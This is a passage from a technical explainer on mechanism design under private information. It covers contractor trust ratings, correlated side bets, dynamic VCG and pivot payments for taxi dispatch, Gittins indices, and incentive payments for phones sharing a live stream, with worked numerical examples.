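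Firm 1's report can't be kept secret in the machine example, because firm 2 gets the machine only if firm 1 has reported 10. The penalty works better when many different reports lead to the same allocation. The penalty also causes trouble when payoffs depend partly on luck, because a firm that earned 7 from a sound machine would report 10 to avoid the penalty, and the planner would learn nothing from the report.

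A planner with a monitor that could measure the machine's output would not have to ask firm 2 at all.

### Contractors who rate one another

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* applies this idea to contractors who know things about each other. In its example, a film company hires firms to render images. One firm keeps claiming a high chance of success, but its images keep disappointing the film company, which has a different standard for success. A firm's honest report of its own reliability is not much use when it and its client disagree about what counts as success.

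The film company therefore asks every contractor to report its own cost and to rate every contractor's chance of success, including its own. It combines the ratings into one estimate for each contractor, called trust. The simplest formula is a weighted average:

trust in *j* = Σₗ wₗ ηₗʲ

where ηₗʲ is contractor *l*'s rating of contractor *j*, and the weights wₗ add up to 1. The company can give more weight to contractors whose standards are close to its own. It then gives the task to the contractor with the highest expected welfare, based on trust and cost.

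Values are now interdependent, since one contractor's rating affects what the company expects from another. A second stage of reports is unnecessary because payments can depend on whether the task succeeds, which everyone can see, and because contractors don't care who else gets the work.

Suppose a task is worth 100, costs either of two contractors 20, and the company averages their ratings.

| | Rating by A | Rating by B | Trust | Expected welfare if hired |
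|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 60 |
| Contractor B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 65 |

B should get the task, but the company can learn this only from A's high opinion of B. If A earned money only by doing the work itself, it would give B a low rating. Without A, the company would have only B's rating of itself and would expect a welfare of 50. If A won the job and had to give up this 50, A would still expect to gain 10.

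To keep A honest, the company has to pay it according to how well B does. If A receives the task's value less B's cost, minus the same 50, it gets 30 when B succeeds and loses 70 when B fails. A expects 15 from an honest rating. It does no work, but its rating raises expected welfare from 50 to 65.

### What would have happened without an agent

The figure of 50 does not show a difficulty with pivot charges when values are interdependent. To compute the charge, the planner leaves the agent out of the calculation, which also removes what the agent knows about everyone else.

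Suppose A's ratings stay the same, but A now rates B at 0.3 and B rates itself at 0.9. Trust in B is 0.6, so hiring B would give an expected welfare of 40. Hiring A would give 60, so A should get the job. The company then has to work out how much welfare it could have had without A.

- If it uses A's rating of B, the answer is 40. But A can lower its charge to 25 by claiming that B never succeeds.
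- If it ignores A's rating, it has only B's word, and the answer is 70. A then expects to lose 10 by taking part, because its charge assumes that B is better than B really is.
- If it fills the gap with the rating that makes the charge smallest, the answer is 25 whatever A says. A is then honest and willing to join, but the company collects less.

The machine raises the same problem. Without firm 1, the planner would give the machine to firm 2, whose value for it depends on q. The planner cannot use firm 1's report of q to set the charge. If the planner instead charges firm 2's average value of 5, an honest firm 1 loses 1 by taking part when the machine is worn out.

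Nath and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that an agent's value depends only on the states of the agents in the selected team, and that anyone outside the team gets nothing. For example, a hospital that sends scans to outside specialists cares only about the skill of the specialists it uses. Leaving one specialist out then removes everything their skill affects, so welfare without them is well defined. The assumption excludes cases in which an absent agent's information still matters, as with the machine and the ratings.

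### Bets on what others will report

The impossibility theorem assumes that agents' states are independent. If the states are related, the planner can use one agent's report to check another's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 how to do this with side bets.

Suppose firm 2 once saw the machine running and formed an impression of it, good or bad, that is right 80% of the time. The planner asks firm 2 for its impression. If firm 1 reports that the machine is sound, it receives 10 for giving it up and must accept a bet in which it wins 3 if firm 2 reports a good impression and loses 12 if firm 2 reports a bad one.

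- If the machine is sound, the bet is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0 on average. Firm 1 expects 10 from honesty, compared with 9 from keeping the machine.
- If the machine is worn out, the bet is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 12 = −9 on average. Firm 1 expects 1 from lying, compared with 4 from honesty.

The bet costs an honest firm nothing on average and makes lying expensive. Crémer and McLean also used such bets, with large enough stakes, to let the planner take everything that agents would otherwise gain from their private information. *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products* (2020) relies on this to collect the full value of a jointly produced good, such as an AI model that several companies train together, from the companies that use it.

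The method works only if a firm's beliefs about what others will report differ enough from one state to another. Suppose the machine could also be in middling condition, in which case there is an even chance that firm 2 had a good impression of it. The value of a bet to a middling machine's owner is then halfway between its value to a sound machine's owner and its value to a worn-out machine's owner. So a bet that costs a middling machine's owner nothing on average cannot penalize both of the other owners for falsely reporting middling condition.

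The stakes also grow quickly as the relation between states weakens. For the machine, the smallest stakes that keep firm 1 honest are:

| Chance that firm 2's impression is right | Firm 1 wins if the impression is good | Firm 1 loses if the impression is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 |
| 55% | 27 | 33 |
| 51% | 147 | 153 |

Moving a sound machine to the right firm raises welfare by only 1. Jehiel and Moldovanu object that such schemes are not very intuitive and may require transfers that grow without limit as the correlation shrinks. As with the contractors' fines, firms may refuse these bets or be unable to pay. The firms could also agree that firm 2 will always report a good impression and that they will share the winnings. They have little reason to do this at stakes of 2, but a strong one at 147.

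The planner must also know exactly what the agents believe. Suppose, in the original bet, firm 1 thinks firm 2 would have a good impression of a sound machine only 70% of the time. Firm 1 then expects to lose 1.5 on the bet and to get 8.5 from reporting honestly, so it reports 0 and keeps the machine.

Small bets can be enough when many agents know something about the same question. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, call an agent informationally small if its report hardly changes the overall estimate once the others have reported. Such an agent gains little from lying, and they show that small changes to the VCG payments restore honest reporting. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) uses two stages. The planner first rewards agents for honest reports of what they know and publishes the resulting estimate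 of the unknown facts. Everyone then works from the same estimate, so the planner can use ordinary VCG as if values were private.

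## Taxi dispatch when drivers' positions are private

In the cases so far, each agent had one private state and the planner made one allocation. A taxi driver's position changes with every trip, so a dispatcher has to keep asking for it. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012; first presented in 2006) uses taxi dispatch to introduce this problem. The dispatcher wants to assign cabs to customers to maximize the drivers' total earnings. The fare for each requested route is public, but only the driver knows where the cab is. A driver on the far side of town may claim to be near a customer to get more fares.

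The dispatcher knows how each cab's situation tends to develop. A Markov decision process describes this by listing the states a cab can be in, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action and the probabilities of the states that may follow. For example, a cab that takes a customer from the centre to the airport might earn 30 and be at the airport next period, while a cab that waits in the centre earns nothing and has a 60% chance of still being there. These probabilities depend only on the cab's present state and action, not on its earlier ones.

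Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a euro next period is worth 90 cents now, and a euro in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 euros. The dispatcher can use all this to work out an optimal plan, which gives the best joint action for every combination of states. To follow the plan, it needs to know only the current states.

### Why a new auction every period fails

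Suppose a station has one pick-up bay, which only one cab can use in each period. Driver A's customer will pay 7 but will leave if no cab comes now. Driver B's customer will pay 8 now or 6 next period. Only the drivers know these figures, and nobody discounts the future.

If the dispatcher runs a new VCG auction for the bay every period and B bids its true value of 8, B wins, pays A's bid of 7 and keeps 1. A's customer leaves, so the drivers earn only 8 between them. If B bids 0 instead, A goes first, and in the next period B has the bay to itself, pays nothing and keeps 6.

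B gains by lying because the auction ignores B's option to wait. The best plan sends A first and B second, for a total value of 13. A's presence lowers the value of B's trip from 8 to 6, so A should pay 2 and B should pay nothing. A then keeps 5 and B keeps 6. If B falsely claimed that its customer would not wait, it would go first, pay 7 and keep only 1.

Here the drivers know everything at the start, so the dispatcher could ask for their full prospects once and use ordinary VCG. Real drivers learn new things all day, so the dispatcher has to give them a reason to be honest in every report.

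### Paying each driver what the others earn

Cavallo and colleagues first propose a scheme called Sequential-Groves, which pays a Groves transfer in every period. The drivers report their states, the dispatcher carries out the optimal plan for those reports, and driver *i* receives

Tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ)

where x is the current action and rⱼ is driver *j*'s current report. In other words, each driver keeps its own fares and also receives the amount that the others earn, as calculated from their reports.

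The proof that honesty is best considers one lie at a time.

1. Suppose the other drivers report truthfully from now on. Driver *i*'s own earnings plus its transfers then equal the earnings of the whole fleet, now and in every later period.
2. Suppose *i* lies now and is honest afterwards. The dispatcher takes an action that suits the false state, then returns to the optimal plan from wherever the cabs have ended up. Driver *i* gets the fleet's expected earnings under a plan whose first step may be wrong.
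3. No plan has higher expected earnings from the true states than the optimal one, so *i* cannot gain from a single lie.
4. A driver who intends to lie several times must have a last lie. By step 3, the driver does at least as well without it, and then without the one before, and so on. Lies in the distant future make almost no difference because of discounting.

The proof depends only on what happens from today onward, so a driver who lied yesterday still does best by reporting honestly today. This makes honest reporting a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which agents respond only to the current state and never gain by deviating. Honesty is also best whatever the other drivers' current states are, so the scheme is ex post incentive compatible within each period.

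Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy. If B always claims to be in the suburbs, B's later reports will not match the dispatcher's forecasts. The dispatcher's plan then no longer maximizes the sum that A receives, and A may gain by lying to correct the plan. The drivers must also discount the future at the same rate as the dispatcher, since a driver who badly needs cash tonight would care too little about the fleet's earnings next week.

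No driver loses by joining, because neither earnings nor transfers are ever negative. But the scheme is expensive. In the station example, each driver ends up with 13, and the dispatcher has to pay 13 in transfers. With 50 drivers, the dispatcher would have to pay 49 times what the whole fleet earns.

### A fixed charge, and a driver who would like to leave

The dispatcher can recover the money with a charge, as long as no driver can influence its own. This is harder than in a one-shot scheme, because the other cabs' current positions depend partly on where driver *i*'s earlier reports led the dispatcher to send them. Cavallo and colleagues therefore calculate the charge once, from starting positions that the dispatcher knows. In their Sequential-VCG scheme, the transfer is

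Tᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) − (1 − δ)Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the discounted total that the other drivers can expect to earn under the optimal plan. A charge of (1 − δ)Cᵢ in every period adds up to Cᵢ after discounting. At the start, each driver therefore expects to keep exactly its own earnings, and the dispatcher expects to break even.

Despite the scheme's name, this is not the pivot charge, which would be based on what the others could earn if *i* were absent. If the dispatcher knew the drivers' prospects at the station from the start, A would keep 7, B would keep 6, and A would not pay the 2 for making B wait.

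A driver may also regret joining the scheme. Cavallo and colleagues give an example with two agents. Agent 2 earns 0.4 in every period. Agent 1 has equal chances of earning 1 or 0 in every later period, and is about to find out which.

| | Agent 2's own earnings | Transfer from agent 1's earnings | Charge | Agent 2's total per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected beforehand | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
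| Agent 1 turns out to earn 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 turns out to earn 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

In the bad case, agent 2 loses 0.1 in every remaining period of the scheme through no fault of its own, so it would like to leave. If it has to stay, reporting truthfully is still its best strategy.

The dispatcher could recalculate the charge from the latest reports, but agents might then misreport to steer one another into bad positions, because an agent's charge is lower when a colleague's prospects are poor. Cavallo and colleagues instead suggest recalculating whenever the dispatcher knows the true states and nobody's reports could have affected them. If all the cabs start each morning at the same garage, the dispatcher can set new charges then, and drivers again expect to do no worse by joining. They add that occasional monitoring could serve the same purpose. In the example,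 once a monitor found that agent 1 was earning nothing, the charge would fall to 0 and agent 2 would return to 0.4. A mid-shift check is less safe than recalculating at the garage, because the positions it reveals depend on where earlier reports led the dispatcher to send the cabs.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

The scheme in Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, keeps drivers willing to stay at all times. Write W₋ᵢ for the highest expected discounted earnings that the other drivers could achieve from their current states if *i* were not there. Driver *i* pays

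pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x, rⱼ) − δE[W₋ᵢ next period, given x]

The second term is what the others earn now when the dispatcher takes action x, and the third is what they could earn from then on without *i*. The charge is the loss that *i*'s presence in this one period causes the others, including any loss of future earnings. At the station, B could earn 8 without A. With A going first, B earns nothing now and can earn 6 next period, so A pays 8 − 0 − 6 = 2.

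This charge depends on where *i*'s past reports led the dispatcher to send the other cabs, but the payments cancel that effect. Suppose that from next period on, *i* can expect to gain the difference between the whole fleet's best earnings and W₋ᵢ. If *i*'s report today reduced the others' prospects, this future gain would rise, but today's charge would rise by the same amount. Driver *i* is left with the fleet's total expected earnings minus today's W₋ᵢ, which *i* cannot change with today's report, so *i* wants the dispatcher to choose the best plan.

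Each driver's expected gain is what it adds to the total, which is never negative, so no driver wants to leave. In the example with earnings of 0.4, agent 2 has no effect on agent 1, so it pays nothing and keeps 0.4 whatever happens. Bergemann and Välimäki call both honesty and participation "periodic ex post", meaning that an agent who learned everyone's current state would still be willing to report truthfully and stay, although later information might make it wish it had reported something else.

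The charges can be far lower than in a one-shot auction, because the losers usually only have to wait. Suppose three cabs need the same repair bay, the repairs are worth 10, 6 and 4, and δ is 0.9. The first cab delays the other two by one period. Without it, their repairs would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 in total, and the delay reduces this to 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.64, so the first cab pays the difference of 0.96. In a one-shot auction for the only slot, it would have paid 6.

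The charges are never negative, so the dispatcher does not need outside money and usually keeps a surplus. It also has to commit only to the current period's payments because, as Bergemann and Välimäki point out, the welfare-maximizing plan stays optimal as time passes.

Other payment schedules would give the same incentives, since an agent cares only about the discounted total. For example, the planner could collect a deposit at the start and pay it back later. Bergemann and Välimäki rule out such schedules by requiring that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. With this requirement, if agents' preferences can vary widely enough, their scheme is the only one that always chooses the best plan and meets both periodic ex post conditions.

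### Transfers that add up to zero in every period

A drivers' cooperative may not want its dispatcher to keep a surplus. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) extended the expected-externality scheme, which balances the budget exactly, to decisions made over many periods.

Repeating that scheme each day does not work. Suppose two drivers compete for one fare on each of two days, and the fare is worth 10 to a driver who is near and 4 to one who is far away, as in the earlier example of two users and one machine. B can expect to earn 6 from a day's fare if A reports that it is far away, and 2.5 if A reports that it is near. Suppose also that A has an 80% chance of being as near or far today as it was yesterday. If B had to pay A the full expected externality, which is the 6 or 2.5, B would expect to pay 3.2 today if A was near yesterday and 5.3 if A was far away. If B's report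 yesterday affected where A went, B would have had a reason to lie, since that could reduce today's payment.

Athey and Segal pay each driver only for the change that its new report makes to the others' expected earnings, now and later. If Δᵢ is that change, the transfer is

Tᵢ = Δᵢ − (1/(n−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Δⱼ

If A was near on the first day, the forecast for B on the second day, before A reports, is 3.2. A's report changes it by −0.7 if A is near and by +2.8 if A is far away. The gap is still 3.5, so A has the same reason to be honest as in the one-shot scheme. But the average change is 0.8 × (−0.7) + 0.2 × 2.8 = 0. It would also be 0 if A had been far away on the first day, so nothing B did that day can change what it expects to pay.

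The transfers add up to zero whatever anyone reports. As in the one-shot scheme, honest reporting is optimal only in the Bayesian sense, and the agents' states must be independent. Participation is not guaranteed, but Athey and Segal can ensure it if agents are patient and their states keep changing, so that nobody's good or bad position lasts forever. Their model also lets agents take hidden actions.

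The scheme has a further weakness with three or more agents. Csóka and Viczián (2026) point out in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* that if agents repeatedly rule out every strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, they may rule out all the efficient outcomes. This problem doesn't arise with two agents, so two-agent examples can hide it.

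An alternative, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, takes the drivers' reports in a fixed order. If a report raises what another driver can expect to earn, that driver pays the reporter the difference. If it lowers it, the reporter pays that driver the difference. An honest driver's expected total therefore stays the same whatever the others report, even if they collude. These guaranteed amounts add up to the highest total the group can achieve, so colluders cannot gain anything extra. The planner still has to know the probabilities of the drivers' states.

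The order of reporting affects who bears the risk, so Csóka and Viczián average the payments over all possible orders. In their example, three farmers each value a calf at a random amount, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The variances of the farmers' final gains add up to 0.145 under the expected-externality scheme and 0.032 under the averaged one. The payments vary more under the averaged scheme, with a total variance of 0.265 compared with 0.161.

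### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | What a driver receives or pays each period | Sense in which honesty is best | Does a driver want to stay? | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential-Groves | Receives what the others earn | Ex post, period by period | Always | Dispatcher pays n − 1 times the fleet's earnings |
| Sequential-VCG | Receives what the others earn, less a fixed charge | Ex post, period by period | At the start, on average | Balances on average |
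| Dynamic pivot | Pays the loss it causes the others | Ex post, period by period | Always | Dispatcher never pays and may keep a surplus |
| Balanced team | Receives the change its report makes to the others' prospects, less a share of the changes that others' reports make | Bayesian | If drivers are patient and positions keep changing | Balances in every period |

All four assume that each agent's earnings depend only on its own state and the joint action, that everyone discounts the future equally, and that the planner knows the correct probabilities. Sequential-VCG also requires the starting states to be known.

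None of these payments requires the dispatcher to observe a driver's effort. Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork* studies projects in which costs, luck and effort are all hidden and unfold together. In its example, a client receives 20 only if two tasks both succeed. Hiring the cheapest pair of contractors yields an expected welfare of 3. A more expensive pair yields 4, because one of them learns early whether it has failed, and if so the other can stop before spending anything. Each contractor promises a result for every report it may send and pays a heavy penalty for any other result. The client's payments depend on the reports so that it ends up with the same amount whether the work succeeds or fails.

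### When the best plan is easy to find

The payments are useful only if the dispatcher can calculate the optimal plan. With 20 cabs and 10 possible positions for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. The calculation becomes manageable when the population is so large that the planner can work with averages, as with thousands of phones, or when only one agent can act at a time and the others' states do not change while they wait.

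John Gittins solved the second case in the 1970s. His method gives each agent a number, now called its Gittins index, which depends only on that agent's own state. The optimal plan is always to choose the agent with the highest index. The index is

Gᵢ = max over stopping rules of E[discounted rewards until stopping] / E[discounted periods until stopping]

which is the best average reward per period that the agent can offer if the planner may stop at any time. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the highest price per turn still worth paying to go on playing.

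Suppose two drivers, A and B, compete for a single licence at a taxi rank, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. B would earn 9 in every period. A has never worked there and is equally likely to earn 10 in every period or nothing, and would find out which in the first period. A's expected earnings are 5 per period, but the planner can give A the licence for one period and let A keep it only if the rank suits A. The expected discounted rewards are then ½ × 100 = 50, and the expected discounted number of periods is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. A's index is 50/5.5, or about 9.09, which is higher than B's index of 9, so A should have the licence first.

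The dynamic pivot mechanism charges A for this trial. Bergemann and Välimäki show that the winner of a licence pays (1 − δ) times what the others could earn in total without it. B alone would earn 90, so A pays 9 per period for as long as it keeps the licence, whatever it learns. A expects to lose 4 in the first period. Half the time, it then gains 1 in every later period, and the discounted expected value of those gains is 4.5. Its overall expected gain is therefore 0.5, which equals what its trial adds to welfare. With three or more drivers, the winner pays more than its best rival currently expects to earn, because without the winner, the planner could still switch among the rivals.

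Cavallo and colleagues use the index to divide up the planner's work. Each agent calculates its own indices, and the planner only compares them. To calculate an agent's charge, the planner uses only the other agents' indices to simulate how they would have fared without that agent. One simulated run gives the right charge on average, and more runs make it vary less. This version no longer breaks even on average and may leave the planner with a surplus.

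Comparing rewards one step ahead can lead to the wrong choice even in small problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes a search in which someone may take 10 immediately or first pay 1 to open either of two boxes, and finally keeps the best prize found. The first box holds 14 with probability ½, the second holds 18 with probability ⅕, and otherwise they are empty.

| | Gain from opening this box and then stopping | Index | Expected result if this box goes first |
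|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 1.0 | 12 | 11.3 |
| Second box | 0.6 | 13 | 11.4 |

The index here is the sure prize that would make opening the box pointless. By this index, the second box is the better one to open first.

A taxi fleet does not meet Gittins's conditions, because many cabs move at once, waiting cabs drift around, and the dispatcher chooses where each cab goes as well as which cab to use. Scully and Terenin argue that index-based rules often still perform well in problems too hard to solve exactly. But if a dispatcher combines such a rule with Groves transfers, drivers may gain by lying to correct a suboptimal plan, which is the problem Nisan and Ronen found.

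### When the dispatcher's model is wrong

A wrong model has the same effect. Suppose the dispatcher at the station believes that no customer ever waits. It will send B first and charge it 7, as the repeated auction did, and B will again do better by hiding its customer until the next period.

The dispatcher could try to learn the model from the drivers' reports. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a seller that does not know how the market changes or what the items are worth to the bidders. The bidders report the value of each allocation after receiving it. The seller also has to estimate how the market would have developed without each bidder, but it never follows the plan it would use without that bidder, so it tries every possible action from time to time. After each change of plan,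 it charges nothing until the market has settled.

If the bidders are honest, the loss compared with a seller who knows the model grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore falls to a tenth when there are a thousand times as many rounds. Averaged over many rounds, bidders lose nothing by being honest, but only if the other bidders stick to a fixed pattern of bidding. Leon and Etesami warn that a dishonest bidder can steer the market into a bad state, and that the seller may take many rounds to notice. They also assume that the market can move from any state to any other in a single step, which is not true of cabs in a city.

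When a planner learns from agents' reports, poor payments can lead to false reports, which lead to worse payments. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, avoid this by starting with payments that would keep agents honest under any beliefs consistent with the evidence. As evidence builds up, the planner can rule out more beliefs and lower the payments. In their main example, workers label images whose correct labels nobody knows. The total loss from not knowing the workers' beliefs grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive scheme can do better in the worst case. They assume that workers care only about the current round, but a driver who expects to work for the same dispatcher for years might accept a loss today to mislead the dispatcher.

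Drivers can also learn from the dispatcher, which may have private information such as a forecast of demand. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) give the example of a seller who knows whether demand is high or low and a buyer who values a good at 0.5 or 1. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high. The buyer is more likely to have the higher value when demand is high, so a buyer with either value who does not know the level of demand expects to break even, and the seller collects the good's full value. After one purchase, however, the buyer knows the level of demand and, if it is high, never buys again. Doval and Smolin prove that when agents' values are private and the planner uses the same rules repeatedly, the planner can do no better than if everyone knew its information from the start.

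## Phones that share a live stream

In a stadium, thousands of phones may be playing the same live commentary while their owners walk around. The phones near any given seat keep changing, so nobody can follow them all the way a taxi dispatcher can keep a record of each cab in a fixed fleet. *Incentivizing Sharing in Realtime D2D Streaming Networks* (Li, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) presents payments designed for this setting.

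A phone can get the stream over its cellular link, which costs its owner money, or over Wi-Fi from phones nearby, which costs almost nothing. If every phone in a small cluster downloads part of the stream and broadcasts it to the others, all the owners save money. But a phone cannot receive a broadcast while it is sending one, so sharing sometimes means missing part of the stream, and each owner would rather have a neighbour's phone do the broadcasting.

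### How a block reaches the cluster

The server cuts the stream into blocks, one for each half-second frame, and each block into ten chunks. It sends random mixtures of the chunks, a technique called random linear coding, and any ten different mixtures are enough to rebuild the block. The phones therefore don't have to keep track of which chunks the others hold.

Each block takes three frames to reach the listener. In the first, the server sends a few chunks to each phone over the cellular link. In the second, the phones broadcast chunks to one another in eight time slots, with one sender per slot. In the third, every phone with ten chunks plays the block, and the others skip it.

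Each phone knows two things that the planner does not:

- It knows how many chunks it received. The server knows how many it sent, but some get lost on the way.
- It knows its deficit, which measures how far it has fallen behind its target. Li and colleagues set the target at 95% of blocks. A missed block raises the deficit by 0.95, and a block that plays lowers it by 0.05, though never below zero.

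The deficit has a cost that rises faster and faster, because listeners mind each further gap more than the one before.

### Who has to miss the block

Suppose four phones hold 5, 4, 3 and 3 chunks. A phone that sends x chunks in the eight slots can receive 8 − x. To end up with ten, it can send at most two fewer chunks than it started with.

| | Phone 1 | Phone 2 | Phone 3 | Phone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
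| Chunks from the cellular link | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chunks it can spare | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chunks held after seven broadcasts | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The four phones can spare seven chunks between them. After that, each phone is still one chunk short, and only one slot is left. The phone that sends the last chunk misses the block, and the other three can play it. If no phone sends, all four miss it.

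Suppose the four phones have deficits of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the cost of a deficit is its square. A phone with deficit d ends up at d + 0.95 if it misses the block and at d − 0.05 if it plays it. The difference between the two squares is 2d + 0.9, so missing the block instead of playing it raises the phones' costs by 4.9, 8.9, 12.9 and 16.9. Phone 1 should send the last chunk because its cost rises the least.

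Li and colleagues prove that a simple rule always minimises the cluster's total cost for the frame. First, phones that could not complete the block anyway send everything they have. Then the others send what they can spare. If that is not enough, phones give up their block one at a time, starting with the lowest deficit.

### Which lies the monitor can expose

A trusted device monitors the phones' broadcasts and reports them for use in calculating the payments. It receives only what the phones send, so it can detect only some false reports.

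| False report | What happens in this frame | Can the monitor tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 holds 5 chunks and claims 8 | The planner may ask it for 6, and it runs out after 5 | Yes |
| Phone 4 holds 3 chunks and claims 4 | It sends the 2 it supposedly can spare, ends up with 9 and misses its own block | No |
| Phone 1 holds 5 chunks and claims 3 | It sends only 3 and completes the block, and phone 2 misses it | No |
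| Phone 1 has a deficit of 2 and claims 5 | Phone 2 sends the last chunk and misses the block | No |

The monitor can thus detect a phone that claims chunks it cannot send when its turn comes. It cannot detect a phone that hides chunks, because a chunk that nobody sends leaves no evidence. It also cannot check deficits, because the phones move from cluster to cluster and Li and colleagues wanted a scheme that keeps no record of the phones' identities.

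The second false report in the table hurts only the phone that makes it. The last two are dangerous because each lowers phone 1's cost by 4.9 and raises phone 2's by 8.9.

Li and colleagues argue that once the planner has set the allocation, no phone gains by staying silent, because no other phone uses its slot and it receives nothing in the meantime. This is true if broadcasting is free, as their model assumes. But phone 1 misses the block whether or not it sends the last chunk, so even a small drain on its battery would make it prefer silence. The planner must therefore pay only for chunks that the monitor has seen. The monitor must also check that each chunk is useful, since a phone could fill its slot by repeating something the others already have.

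In practice, Li and colleagues give the role of monitor to the device that sets up the local network. If that device belongs to one of the listeners, its owner has a stake in the outcome.

### Paying the phone that gives up its block

The pivot charge works here too, but it becomes a payment to phone 1 because phone 1's presence helps the others. In the last slot alone, phone 2 would have to send if phone 1 were absent, and would lose 8.9. Phone 1 therefore receives 8.9 for giving up a block worth 4.9 to it, and gains 4. If it claimed a deficit of 5, it would get the block but no payment, leaving it 4 worse off than if it reported honestly. If its deficit were really 5, it would forgo the payment of 8.9 to get a block worth 10.9, and phone 2 would rightly send instead.

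Phone 1 also contributes its five cellular chunks, and a full pivot payment would cover those as well. Every phone that completes the block keeps at least two of its own chunks unsent. Phones 2, 3 and 4 hold ten chunks between them, so filling the eight slots without phone 1 would leave two unsent, enough for only one of them to complete the block. Phones 2 and 3 would miss it, for a total loss of 8.9 + 12.9 = 21.8. Phone 1 should receive this amount for the frame.

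The larger payment also deters phone 1 from hiding chunks. If it claims to have three chunks instead of five, it plays the block, but phone 2 loses 8.9 and phone 1's payment falls to 12.9. If it reports truthfully, it ends up with 21.8 − 4.9 = 16.9.

By the same calculation, phone 2 should receive 12.9, because phone 3 would miss the block without phone 2. Phones 3 and 4 would get nothing. The planner pays out 34.7 in total and collects nothing, so the money has to come from another source.

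### A crowd too large to follow

These payments cover one frame, but a phone that misses a block carries a higher deficit into the next frame. Li and colleagues note that the dynamic pivot mechanism could handle this carryover for a fixed group. In a crowd, however, each phone would need beliefs about what every other phone will do. Even a cluster of four phones has about 370 billion combinations of states, since each phone has 260 possible deficits and three possible numbers of chunks.

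The mean-field approximation avoids this problem by having each phone treat its future neighbours as random draws from a fixed distribution instead of as individuals with histories. This is reasonable when there are many clusters and phones move often, since a phone rarely meets the same neighbours twice and no single phone has much effect on the population.

The model shuffles the phones into new clusters after every frame. Each phone also has a 0.05% chance of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with a randomly drawn deficit, so a phone stays for 2,000 frames on average. The chance of staying, 0.9995, plays the same role as the discount factor in taxi dispatch.

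The assumed distribution has to match the one that results from the phones' behaviour. Suppose every phone assumes that its neighbours' deficits follow a distribution ρ, which determines the payments. If the phones report honestly, the allocation rule determines how often each phone misses a block, and therefore the long-run distribution of its deficit. In a mean-field equilibrium, this long-run distribution is also ρ, and each phone does best by following the behaviour that produced it.

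Li and colleagues prove that such a ρ exists if phones report truthfully. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which requires that a small change in the assumed distribution cause only a small change in the resulting one. The deficits must also stay bounded on average, which they do because phones eventually leave.

The paper's argument that there is only one such distribution is weaker. It assumes that a phone's deficit would change in the same way under either of two candidate distributions, but whether a phone has to give up its block depends on its neighbours' deficits, which would differ between the two. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the approximation stays accurate indefinitely.

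*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) applies mean-field methods to other design problems, namely large auctions and incentives for large populations.

### Two views of the same allocation

The approximation makes the cluster's interests differ from the phone's. The cluster will contain different phones in the next frame whatever it does now, so its best allocation minimises the total cost of the current frame. This is the rule described above, which Li and colleagues write as a*.

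A phone carries its deficit to the next cluster, so the best allocation from its point of view minimises the total cost of its present cluster plus the expected cost of all the clusters it will join later. Li and colleagues write this allocation as ã. It includes the lasting effect of a missed block on this phone but not on its neighbours, whom the phone will probably never meet again, so it can differ from an allocation that includes the lasting effect on every phone.

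The transfer uses three quantities, all of them costs added up over the rest of the phone's stay:

- W(r) is the lowest expected total cost of phone 1's present and future clusters, given the reports r.
- V(a, θ₁) is phone 1's own part of the cost if its true state is θ₁ and the cluster uses allocation a.
- H(r₋₁) is the corresponding total for the other phones if phone 1 were absent. Phone 1's report cannot affect it.

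The transfer to phone 1 is

t₁ = [V(a*(r), r₁) − V(ã(r), r₁)] + H(r₋₁) − [W(r) − V(ã(r), r₁)]

The two terms with ã cancel, which leaves

t₁ = V(a*(r), r₁) + H(r₋₁) − W(r)

In the last-slot example, H is the others' cost when phone 2 sends, and W − V is their cost when phone 1 sends. The difference is 8.9, as before.

An honest phone's cost minus its transfer is W(θ₁, r₋₁) − H(r₋₁). This looks like the result of a Groves transfer, and Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy in every frame.

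### A gap in the proof

The proof has to compare this cost with the cost of lying. If phone 1's true state is θ₁ and it reports r₁, its cost after the transfer is

W(r) − H(r₋₁) + [V(a*(r), θ₁) − V(a*(r), r₁)]

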